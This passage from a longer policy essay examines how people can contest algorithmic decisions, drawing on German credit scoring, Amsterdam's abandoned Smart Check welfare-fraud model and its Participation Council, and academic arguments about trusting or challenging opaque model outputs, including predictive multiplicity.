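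Accountability also gives the agency a reason to choose a method it can explain. If only lenders had to answer for refusals, SCHUFA could sell the most accurate score it could build and leave the lenders to deal with the complaints.

But the lender knows what is at stake. By the threshold rule from the tax example, a company that earns *m* if the customer pays and loses *L* if she doesn't should accept her only if her risk of default is below *m* / (*m* + *L*). A bank that would earn €1,000 on a loan and lose €9,000 on a default should refuse anyone whose risk is above 10%. A phone company that would gain or lose €100 can accept risks of up to 50%. A woman with a 20% risk should therefore get the phone but not the loan, and the agency's estimate can be right in both cases. But the formula includes only the company's gains and losses. The woman may lose a job if she has no phone, and the phone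 company can take that into account better than the agency can.

The lender can also learn more about the applicant. German lenders must by law examine a borrower's income, spending and other circumstances. But the Hamburg research institute iff (2026) notes that the check only has to be proportionate to the loan's type, size, length and risks, and that the law does not clearly define what a lender must ask for. For a small loan, a lender may be tempted to ask for little beyond the score. It would be more tempted if the agency alone were accountable for refusals, because the score would then protect the lender from blame, much as Albright thinks a recommendation protects a judge.

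American law instead requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Lenders therefore need reasons from whoever makes the score, such as card balances too high for the credit limit. This weakens one of the CJEU's arguments, that lenders generally lack the information to explain a score, because a law can require them to get it. But a list of reasons does not let the applicant or the lender check the formula, and the lender has little incentive to investigate a score maker for an applicant it has just turned away.

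The German complaints suggest that people need both SCHUFA and the lender to answer to them. The man with the wrong moving date needs SCHUFA to correct its records, since a loan officer can do little for him beyond ignoring the score. Rechecking the 12 criteria would not help the man with €300,000, because SCHUFA would find no error in them. He needs a loan officer who will look at his bank statement. If they can work out which company is responsible, both men should be able to take their complaints to it from November.

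## Residents: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam asked welfare recipients about a risk model while the city was still building it, whereas a German borrower can dispute a credit score only after an agency has produced it. Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had recently done great harm with another risk model.

In 2019 the public learned that the national government had been using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, hoping to find fraud in childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the whole government resigned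 in 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the algorithm played a leading role in the scandal, although officials still had to make the accusations.

### A model that people could read

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities. If something seems wrong, the caseworker can pass the file to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or turn up at her home. Her payments may be late in the meantime. In more than half of these investigations, the city finds no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who used to investigate fraud himself, told the journalists that this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

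In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over caseworkers' initial screening of welfare applications. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated. One document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine. For each characteristic, such as the applicant's savings, this kind of model learns a curve showing how the risk rises or falls, then adds up the values from all the curves. A reader can see how much each characteristic contributed to a score. The Dutch police intelligence officers had asked for this and never got it. The final version used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's total assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and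 age, and the developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account of the journalists' own tests.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations and had the same weakness as the tax office's records. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that the model would reproduce historic biases. The city admitted that its staff had some room for interpretation when they labelled an old case "investigation worthy". More than half of the training cases had this label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population.

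Employees, not Smart Check, were meant to make the decisions about flagged cases. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged case deserved an investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to prevent automation bias.

### The Participation Council's advice

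The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare policy, did not. The council's ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), allowed up to 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for welfare clients and most of the others for organisations that represented them. It barred the council from advising on individual cases, so members could not have interpreted a particular applicant's score, but they could say what the model would mean for people like themselves.

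City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, recalled the members asking, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" They remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop, and they took no further part in the development.

Openresearch.amsterdam, where the city describes its research projects, lists three objections, including the council's view that variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the model. The city accepted much of this criticism. It removed age and other suspect variables and used fewer variables overall.

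The council also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city answered in the Algorithm Register that a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. Out of 1,000 applications, caseworkers would flag about 70 and find nothing in more than half of those, so at most 35 would have a real problem. A model that found the same 35 by flagging only 50 people would spare 20 others an investigation, but it would still run the personal data of all 1,000 applicants through a risk model, which the council objected to.

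Its third complaint was that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The city did publish Smart Check in the register in the spring of 2023, but elected city council members heard about the project only that March, when officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city council was "being informed" and had no vote.

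Removing a variable could answer the first objection, but no change to the model could have answered the other two, which were about whether the city should have such a model at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group". The council's members may well have been emotional, but they had also given him a percentage and an argument about proportion.

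### Four ways to count wrongful flags

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts ran the model on recent applications. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

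Whether these results count as unfair depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives the following figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

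The model disadvantaged foreigners on the first three measures but Dutch people on the last, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often wrong.

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This is a humane reason, but equalizing that measure can still leave honest applicants in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. Dividing the second row by the third shows that 53% of Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 40% of foreign applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 13.7% of all applicants in each group, an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being flagged (13.7/53), and an honest foreign applicant a 34% chance (13.7/40).

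The developers also could not have equalised every measure. When the share of people who need investigating differs between two groups, an imperfect model that treats the groups equally on one of these measures will generally treat them unequally on another. Somebody has to decide which inequality matters most. A welfare recipient can have a sensible opinion about that without knowing any statistics, but the Participation Council had left by then.

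The developers corrected the model by changing the weight of each training case. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and errors in the training data, so the model was less likely to treat traits common among migrants as warning signs. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

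However, the correction increased the model's bias against full-time parents, who had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, argued that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or only against those in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to find.

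### The pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, although the city and the journalists give slightly different dates. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more accurate. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners.

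Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low. As a rough calculation, if half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of real applications did, the model's odds were about 13 times too high, unless someone had corrected them. An application at the threshold of 0.56 would then have had about a 9% probability of deserving investigation. By the threshold rule from the tax example, that would suit an office that considers missing a bad application ten times as harmful as investigating a good one. This ratio conflicts with the city's aim of bothering fewer people, and probably nobody chose it.

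Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the bias, which is itself uncertain. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the difference of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about three points, so it could be due to chance. The same 22% relative difference would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more wrongful flags. Openresearch.amsterdam calls the city's bias analysis inconclusive, which is defensible.

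Its other claim, that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, is harder to accept. If the city investigated more people with nearly the same success rate, it must have investigated more of them needlessly. Lighthouse Reports has published its code and data, so outsiders can check its version, though the data came from the city. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. The officials could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results.

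Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left the city with no caseworker decisions from the same months for comparison. If the city had sent every second application to a caseworker, as the Dane County trial alternated cases, it could have compared the two directly and might have settled the question.

### The decision to stop

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to abandon it because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed with him the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

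The reason given on the city's project page is that Smart Check could not meet, "with certainty", the condition of preventing unintended discrimination. No further testing could have met that condition, because another year of data would have narrowed the margin of error without reducing it to zero. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely, and that one can really establish it only after it has happened. If the city meant "certainty" literally, it could have rejected the model in 2022 without running the pilot.

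The caseworkers could not meet that condition either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping meant returning to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet was not surprised that the old process discriminated, since her group had always said so. The tests had at least produced figures that supported her, and the city could use them to improve the caseworkers' screening without a model.

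### What residents can judge

The Participation Council's advice held up fairly well, although the council never saw the pilot's results. Several of the most important questions about Smart Check were about welfare, which the council's members knew about, though they had no special insight into boosting machines.

Residents have the advantage of knowing how records can give a wrong picture of someone's life. Smart Check counted the addresses an applicant had on file. A data scientist may see a pattern associated with incorrect applications, while someone who has slept on friends' sofas after a divorce may see an ordinary bad year. GIJN reports that a Danish algorithm called Really Single is meant to predict claimants' relationship status, partly from "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns. People who live in such households are well placed to suggest other explanations for those patterns.

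Residents also know the harm an error does. City officials can only estimate the harm of a needless investigation from outside, while a claimant can describe waiting for a late payment with the rent due. She might also have had a firm answer if anyone had asked whether catching one bad application justified ten needless investigations.

None of this requires reading code. Vestby and Vestby (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Police*, argue that people without expertise in machine learning can and should review models, and should question, among other things, the data a model is trained on and the goal it is trained to meet. The objection to year of birth was about the data. De Zwart questioned the goal by asking why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. This kind of public review can also help people who cannot see their own scores,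 such as the parents in Allegheny County.

Better safeguards might not have changed the members' minds. In a study of benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change recipients' basic opposition to it. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design, which is good advice if the city is willing to be told not to build the system.

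### Who speaks for whom

About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare at the end of 2024, and no group of 15 of them could represent the rest. The council also included organisations with their own positions, and the city executive appointed its members, usually on the council's nomination. Smart Check scored new applicants, who might have had no connection with any of these organisations. The reweighting helped migrants and hurt full-time parents, so even claimants did not share a single interest. Other residents, who pay for welfare, also have a legitimate interest in whether the money goes to people who qualify.

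These are good reasons not to let such a council decide alone, but weaker reasons to ignore its advice, because the officials and consultants who approved Smart Check represented welfare applicants even less.

The council also had limited time and expertise. The ordinance gave it four weeks to answer a request for advice, with one extension of up to four more, and allowed the city to disregard late advice. The council relied on the developers to explain the model. Its members could spot a suspicious variable on a list, but could hardly have spotted a shift in bias that appeared only after reweighting and live use. The developers did not foresee that shift either. When the council withdrew in March 2022, it gave up its chance to question the fairness measure and the threshold, though staying might have looked like consent.

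The council's greatest weakness was its lack of power. The city executive had to consider its advice explicitly but did not have to follow it, and the ordinance did not require written reasons for rejecting it. One of the council's official purposes was to widen support for carrying out the welfare laws, which was awkward for members who opposed a policy altogether. The council advised the city to stop, and the alderman decided to do so twenty months later. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played "a crucial role" in development. Participation did improve the list of variables, but the city continued with the model despite the council's advice to stop.

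IEAI (2025), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich that ran its own workshops with Amsterdam residents, sees the difficulty as making participation meaningful and giving it real impact. The elected city council had more power to influence the decision than the Participation Council did. Groot Wassink said he would have found a biased pilot very difficult to justify, and that parties would rightly have criticised him. He had to answer to those parties in a public debate but only had to consider the Participation Council's letter. A city could combine the two by requiring the elected council to vote before any live test, with access to the residents' advice and the executive's written reply. Members like IJmker would then have had the 3% figure before the city ran the model on 1,600 people.

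The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The decision does not connect the abolition with Smart Check. For about a year the city consulted client organisations without an ordinance.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a new Advisory Council of six to 12 members. The council has six weeks to give advice, and the city must provide explanations, training and help with writing the advice. This may make up for some of the old council's lack of expertise, although the help comes from the body the new council is supposed to criticise. Former members of the Participation Council may not join, so that other people get a turn, but this also excludes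 everyone who spent those months questioning Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), an amendment from that October, also lets the executive appoint people with relevant experience who are neither clients nor their representatives, with at least six seats intended for clients and representatives.

That is still more than many Dutch claimants have. In advice to the town of Ridderkerk, MBR (2023) quotes the national ombudsman's complaint that many municipalities ignore their duty to involve clients. The ombudsman also complains that the general advisory councils that often replace client councils are a surrogate for them. Amsterdam has kept a council specifically for welfare. Bodaar says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applications again. If a later executive decides otherwise, it will not have to consult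 the new council, and if it does, it can proceed whatever the council advises.

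## Should an output be accepted or treated as open to challenge?

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the city having a fraud model at all. Once an organisation has a model, the people who read its outputs face the narrower question of whether to accept them. A caseworker who cannot see why an application scored 0.6 can accept the score because the model is usually right, or treat it as a claim that still needs support in this case. There are serious arguments for both approaches, but they rest on premises that hold only for some models.

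### The case for trusting a good record

The oldest evidence for accepting an output predates machine learning. In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts, who weighed the facts in their heads, with formulas, which combined the facts by a fixed rule, at predicting outcomes such as whether a student would fail or a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In the twenty or so studies he found, the formula nearly always did at least as well as the expert. Grove and colleagues reached a similar result in 2000 from 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

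These results support accepting an output only if new cases resemble the old ones and the predicted outcome is all the reader cares about. A judge who thinks a young defendant is less to blame, for example, also cares about culpability. The studies also provide limited evidence about opaque predictions, because many of the formulas were simple sums that anyone could check.

Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But in 1989 Meehl and two colleagues warned that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many.

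The bioethicist Alex John London defended opaque models in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. Medical theories about why a treatment ought to work have often turned out to be wrong, so a good explanation is weaker evidence than it seems. Careful testing can show that a treatment works without showing why. London concluded that a hospital which rejects an accurate model in favour of a less accurate one it can explain may be harming its patients by insisting on a standard that medicine itself does not meet.

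The comparison with aspirin is fair only if the model has passed a comparable test. Researchers test a drug by whether patients get better, but they often test a model only by whether its outputs match the labels in old records. The Colorado trial of a child-welfare score came closer to a drug trial because it counted children's injuries. A model's accuracy also depends on whom it is used on, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that test results reliably predict performance in use only if the test set is large enough and the new cases come from the same distribution as the old. Models often fail in practice because conditions have changed or because they learned a misleading pattern from the training data.

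Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the argument a basis in the theory of knowledge in 2021. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Most people are justified in believing what they see without knowing how their eyes work. They argue that a doctor can similarly be justified in believing an opaque model's output if there are good signs that the model is reliable, such as tests of the software, checks that its results are stable, its history of success and failure, and the expert knowledge that went into building it. But they do not think a justified belief is enough to justify treatment, because the doctor still has to work out what would be best for the patient.

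Few doctors could collect this evidence themselves, and patients could not. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts test and monitor the model and everyone else is entitled to assurance that they have. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who build and use the model. By that standard, a nursing-home patient had little reason to accept an estimate from nH Predict, since the company behind it could cite no peer-reviewed study of its accuracy.

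### Doubts that disappear into a number

In *Doubtful Algorithms*, the political geographer Louise Amoore thinks that a model's output conceals how uncertain it is. A neural network may contain hundreds of millions of weights, which its designers adjust while watching whether the outputs move towards or away from a target. One designer of border-control software told her that he "plays with" his networks, then takes them to the officers in the next building to try out. Small changes in the weights can change a decision, yet the finished network returns a single value between 0 and 1. Amoore says the doubts are still inside the calculation, but the official who receives the number cannot see them, and the decision appears to be beyond doubt.

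Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA put the chance of a failed mission at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission of inquiry, asked engineers for their own estimates, which were 1 in 25 for the seals in the rocket boosters and 1 in 200 for the engines. The night before the launch, the engineers who made the seals had warned NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch until then. It was 28°F (−2°C). NASA's managers, who had seen 24 flights without a failed mission, decided that the evidence about temperature was incomplete and disregarded it.

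That record was much weaker than it looked. If the risk on each flight really was 1 in 25, the chance of 24 successes in a row was

(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

So a run of 24 safe flights would be unsurprising even if the seal engineers were right. None of those flights had taken place in such cold weather, either. A careful reliabilist would have refused to launch for these reasons, without having to reject the idea of trusting a record.

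Amoore, however, wants more than better statistics. She argues that pointing out a model's errors is not enough, since designers use them to adjust the next version. She also has little faith in the "human in the loop", whom she calls "an impossible figure" because nobody can engage with all the doubts hidden in such a calculation. She offers no procedure for recovering those doubts, and wonders whether one could ask today's programmers to write theirs on slips of paper. She also blames the number for removing doubt, but an output of 0.56 still indicates a good deal of it. The doubt is mostly lost afterwards, when a threshold turns the number into "approve" or "high risk".

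The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt proposes a practice that organisations could adopt, which she calls agonistic machine learning. Anyone who bases decisions about people on a model must explore other ways of modelling the same person or event, so that the models can be used to challenge each other. She assumes that there is usually more than one defensible way to represent a person as data, and that a designer's choice among them reflects the designer's purposes. An official who sees a second model disagree with the first is unlikely to treat the first one's answer as beyond doubt. But the comparison is useful only to the extent that the models differ. Two tax models trained on the same inspection files would both reproduce the inspectors' suspicion of plumbers, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that they were right.

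### How often to override

Suppose a doctor and a model each answer the same yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases. The model is right in 900 and the doctor in 800, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 260 cases. The model will be right in 180 of these and the doctor in 80.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 900 |
| Always follows her own view | 800 |
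| Overrides the model half the time, at random | 850 |
| Overrides 60 of the model's 80 errors, and 30 of its 180 correct answers | 930 |

Overriding the model raises accuracy only if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. In the last row, she is right in two thirds of them. A doctor who overrides whenever she disagrees is right in less than a third of her overrides and loses the model's advantage in accuracy.

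But she can't tell which 100 answers are wrong just from knowing that 900 are correct. For that she needs a fact about the particular case, like Meehl's broken leg. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that is 95% accurate and predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron often causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. If he knows enough about iron to see why this matters, he has good reason to think he is among the 5% of cases the model gets wrong, even if he accepts that it is 95% accurate.

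### The doctor's dilemma

A doctor may disagree with a reliable but opaque model without being able to point to a decisive fact that it missed. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, describe one who favours treatment X when the model, which is more accurate than human doctors, recommends treatment Y. If she sticks to X, she knowingly chooses the option that is likely to be worse. If she switches to Y, she acts against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, and she cannot fully explain her reasons to the patient or anyone else.

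A transparent model could spare her this choice. In another of their examples, the doctor sees that the model's recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity. She investigates, learns that people of that ethnicity are more prone to a certain genetic disease, and changes her mind. If the association had been a mistake, she might have spotted that too. Lim and colleagues use the term "critical engagement" for assessing why the model made its recommendation and deciding whether those reasons should change one's own view. They count a model as transparent if a practitioner can, in practice, find out what matters about how it reached its output. This includes simple models and opaque ones paired with a second model whose explanations follow the first closely.

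Transparency can also help doctors learn something they can use with future patients. In one study that Lim and colleagues cite, a model of survival after cardiac arrest gave unexpected weight to creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors measure to check the kidneys. Researchers later developed a new score, which included creatinine, to decide who should receive a treatment that takes over the work of the heart and lungs.

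One objection is that the real reasons for a model's output may make no sense to anybody. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of Hal, a patient who learns that a model recommended palliative care instead of chemotherapy largely because he plays badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may stand for an active life, and that Hal's doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he values. This reply is rather generous, because a doctor can find a story to fit almost any variable, and the story may have nothing to do with why badminton was in the data. Lim and colleagues do see this danger in a second AI that writes plausible justifications for whatever the first one recommends, which they compare to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions.

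The evidence that reasons make doctors more careful is mixed. Lim and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance on automated systems, though the effect depended on the field and the kind of explanation. In the Seoul experiment, better-written reasons made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. A language model wrote those reasons, and a doctor could not easily tell whether they reflected how it reached its answer. They may not have, so they would not necessarily count as transparent in Lim and colleagues' sense.

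The lung radiologists could resolve the dilemma by checking the scan themselves. A doctor choosing between two treatments can't check the output that way, so transparency matters more to her.

Lim and colleagues do not claim that transparency is always preferable. A hospital might reasonably prefer a more accurate opaque model, especially for emergencies. In a study of children with cardiac arrest, each extra minute before the ambulance arrived cut the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%. At that rate, a five-minute delay nearly halves the odds, and few explanations would justify waiting that long.

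### Building the challenge into the tool

Professionals could question a model more easily if it were designed to be questioned. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020), in *Shaping Our Tools*, argue that predictive models have made it harder for experts to review a system's rules. In older expert systems, programmers wrote down rules given to them by doctors or lawyers, and other members of those professions could review them. Users of a machine-learning model often have to infer its rules from its inputs and outputs, and the rules may change when the model is updated.

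Kluttz and colleagues doubt that transparency or explanations will solve this problem. A doctor may be unable to understand a model even with its full code and data. If the model uses 500 variables to assess breast cancer risk, a useful explanation has to pick out a few, and the right few may differ from one patient to the next. Kluttz and colleagues therefore want systems to be contestable, meaning that professionals can question and correct them during their work instead of appealing afterwards. These professionals include lawyers who use software to find the relevant documents in a lawsuit.

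They borrow some practical suggestions from a team that built a tool for assessing psychotherapists. Developers should introduce such a system in stages, starting with expert users who can give feedback. Users should be able to trace a prediction back to what produced it and to record their disagreements. Recording disagreements takes little effort and would have helped in Allegheny County, where call screeners corrected many faulty scores one at a time and apparently nobody noticed that the same fault had caused them.

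Letting the model learn from these corrections automatically would be riskier. A model trained on the Kentucky judges' overrides as if they were expert feedback, for example, would learn to reproduce their racial disparity, so somebody has to check the challenges as well as the outputs. Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design a research agenda, not a set of settled techniques, and acknowledge that studies have not established whether explanations lead to better decisions.

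The proposal is also mainly for professionals. An applicant the bank has refused does not use the system and cannot correct it as she goes along. She needs to know what would count as showing that the bank was wrong.

### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

To answer this, Freiesleben and colleagues judge the bank by its own standards. They separate what the bank wants to know, what it could work out from good data, and what it learns from its model.

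Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if she would not. The bank wants to lend to people who would repay, so the normatively correct decision, *d*\*, is to approve if *y* = 1 and refuse if *y* = 0. But nobody can observe *y* when she applies. The bank has only data about her, *x*, such as her income and debts. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with those data repays, and τ the threshold the bank has chosen. The epistemically correct decision is then to

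approve if *p*(*x*) > τ, and otherwise refuse.

This is the best the bank can do with those data and the risk it has decided to accept. The bank does not know *p*(*x*) either. It uses a model's estimate, p̂, and whatever data it has on file, x̃, which may be wrong. Its actual decision is to

approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise refuse.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *d*\*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what *p*(*x*) warrants. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the bank refuses four women because its model gives each of them 0.40:

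| | True probability, given her data | Would she repay? | Her refusal is contestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.40 | Yes | Normatively |
| Bea | 0.60 | No | Epistemically |
| Cleo | 0.60 | Yes | In both ways |
| Dora | 0.40 | No | In neither way |

The bank reasoned correctly about Ana, although she is one of the 40 in 100 such applicants who would have repaid. It made a mistake about Bea but was lucky. Nobody at the bank can tell the four women's cases apart, and the women may not be sure either.

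The same notation distinguishes contesting from recourse. Recourse is advice, given on the assumption that *y* is 0, about what an applicant can change so that she would repay and the bank would lend. It could help Dora, but Ana and Cleo would already repay, so they do not need to change anything about themselves.

Freiesleben and colleagues use "correct" in a narrow sense. Their definitions deal only with whether the bank got its facts and estimates right. They accept that people can also contest decisions on other grounds, as when an applicant thinks that banks should not use data about her neighbourhood or that τ is too high.

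### Mistakes about somebody else

Software that explains a model's outputs might seem to give an applicant the evidence she needs to challenge a decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant who would have got the opposite decision. LIME tests the model on slightly altered versions of her data and fits a straight line to the results, to show whether each variable raises or lowers the estimate. Anchors looks for a few conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same for nearly everyone like her. If an explanation clashes with common sense, for instance because asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she seems to have found a fault in the model.

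Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a person's common sense clashes with a model that makes a decision about her, and her common sense is right, then the model is wrong about her or about someone with similar data. The clash alone therefore doesn't show that the decision about her is wrong.

In the simple world they use to demonstrate this, each applicant has one characteristic, *x*, between 0 and 1, and her true probability of repaying equals *x*. The threshold is 0.5, so the bank should approve everyone above 0.5. Its model has learned something odd:

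p̂ = 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, and p̂ = 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

The estimate rises until *x* reaches 0.5 and then falls, and the bank approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. She learns from her counterfactual explanation that someone at 0.26 would have got the loan. She reasonably objects that the two of them are almost the same and that the bank should treat them alike. The bank should do so by refusing them both, because her refusal is correct and the approval at 0.26 is the mistake.

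LIME does no better for an applicant at 0.60. It correctly reports that a higher *x* would lower her estimate, when a higher *x* should raise it. Her estimate is also wrong, at 0.80 instead of 0.60. But the bank approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her, and it should. Anchors has the same problem for an applicant at 0.55. Its rule, that the bank approves anyone between 0.25 and 0.75, conflicts with the sound principle of refusing everyone below 0.5. The conflict shows that the bank is wrong about people at 0.49, but it gives no reason to challenge the applicant's own approval.

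They also found two conflicting decisions in data on 1,000 German borrowers. The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. One of these decisions is clearly wrong, but it could be either. The model was a deliberately overcomplicated decision tree that was right 68% of the time. Since 70% of the borrowers were good risks, a bank that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. An applicant who knew that might have had a stronger complaint about the model's accuracy than about the conflicting decisions.

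### One applicant, two models

Predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same person, is the first kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues think can overturn a decision. Suppose a bank uses the same loan records and procedure to train two models. Both pass the same accuracy test, and they differ only in something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. The first model estimates that one applicant has a 0.47 probability of repaying, and the second estimates 0.56. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank refuses her loan if it uses the first model and approves it if it uses the second.

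Her data can justify only one of these decisions. If her true probability is above 0.5, the first model is wrong about her, and otherwise the second is. So a bank that picks between the models at random has a 50% chance of picking the wrong one.

The same reasoning works for any number of models. If a share *r* of them approve her and 1 − *r* refuse, a random pick is wrong with probability 1 − *r* when approval is warranted, and with probability *r* when refusal is. Either way, the chance of a mistake is at least

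min(*r*, 1 − *r*).

This is only a minimum, and two models are too few to estimate it well, because with two the formula can give only 0 or 0.5. Suppose that 90% of all the models the bank could have trained would approve her, so that the true minimum is 0.10. Two random models would then disagree 18% of the time, and the estimate would average 0.09. That average is slightly too low, as Freiesleben and colleagues show it will generally be, but whenever the two models did disagree, the estimate would be 0.5, which is five times too high. An applicant who has found one model that disagrees with the bank's should therefore ask the bank to train a hundred, to get a more reliable estimate.

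If all hundred models agree, the minimum would be 0, but she and the bank still can't be sure the prediction is right. Models that learned from the same records can all make the same mistake.

The bank might average the two estimates, which gives 0.515 and a loan. But the average is a third model, with no better reason to trust it, and it clears the threshold by only 0.015. It makes more sense to compare the harm each mistake would do. A threshold of 0.5 means that the bank considers a bad loan and a wrongly refused one equally harmful. If the true probability is 0.56, refusing her does more expected harm than lending, by 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 times the harm of a bad loan. If it is 0.47, lending does more expected harm, by 0.06. The bank therefore has little at stake either way, while she may have a great deal, so it could reasonably have someone spend half an hour on her bank statements.

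If the models had given her 0.20 and 0.80, the same formula would still yield 0.5, but the bank would have learned that it knows almost nothing about applicants like her. A wrong decision could also cost it five times as much.

### Wrong data and missing evidence

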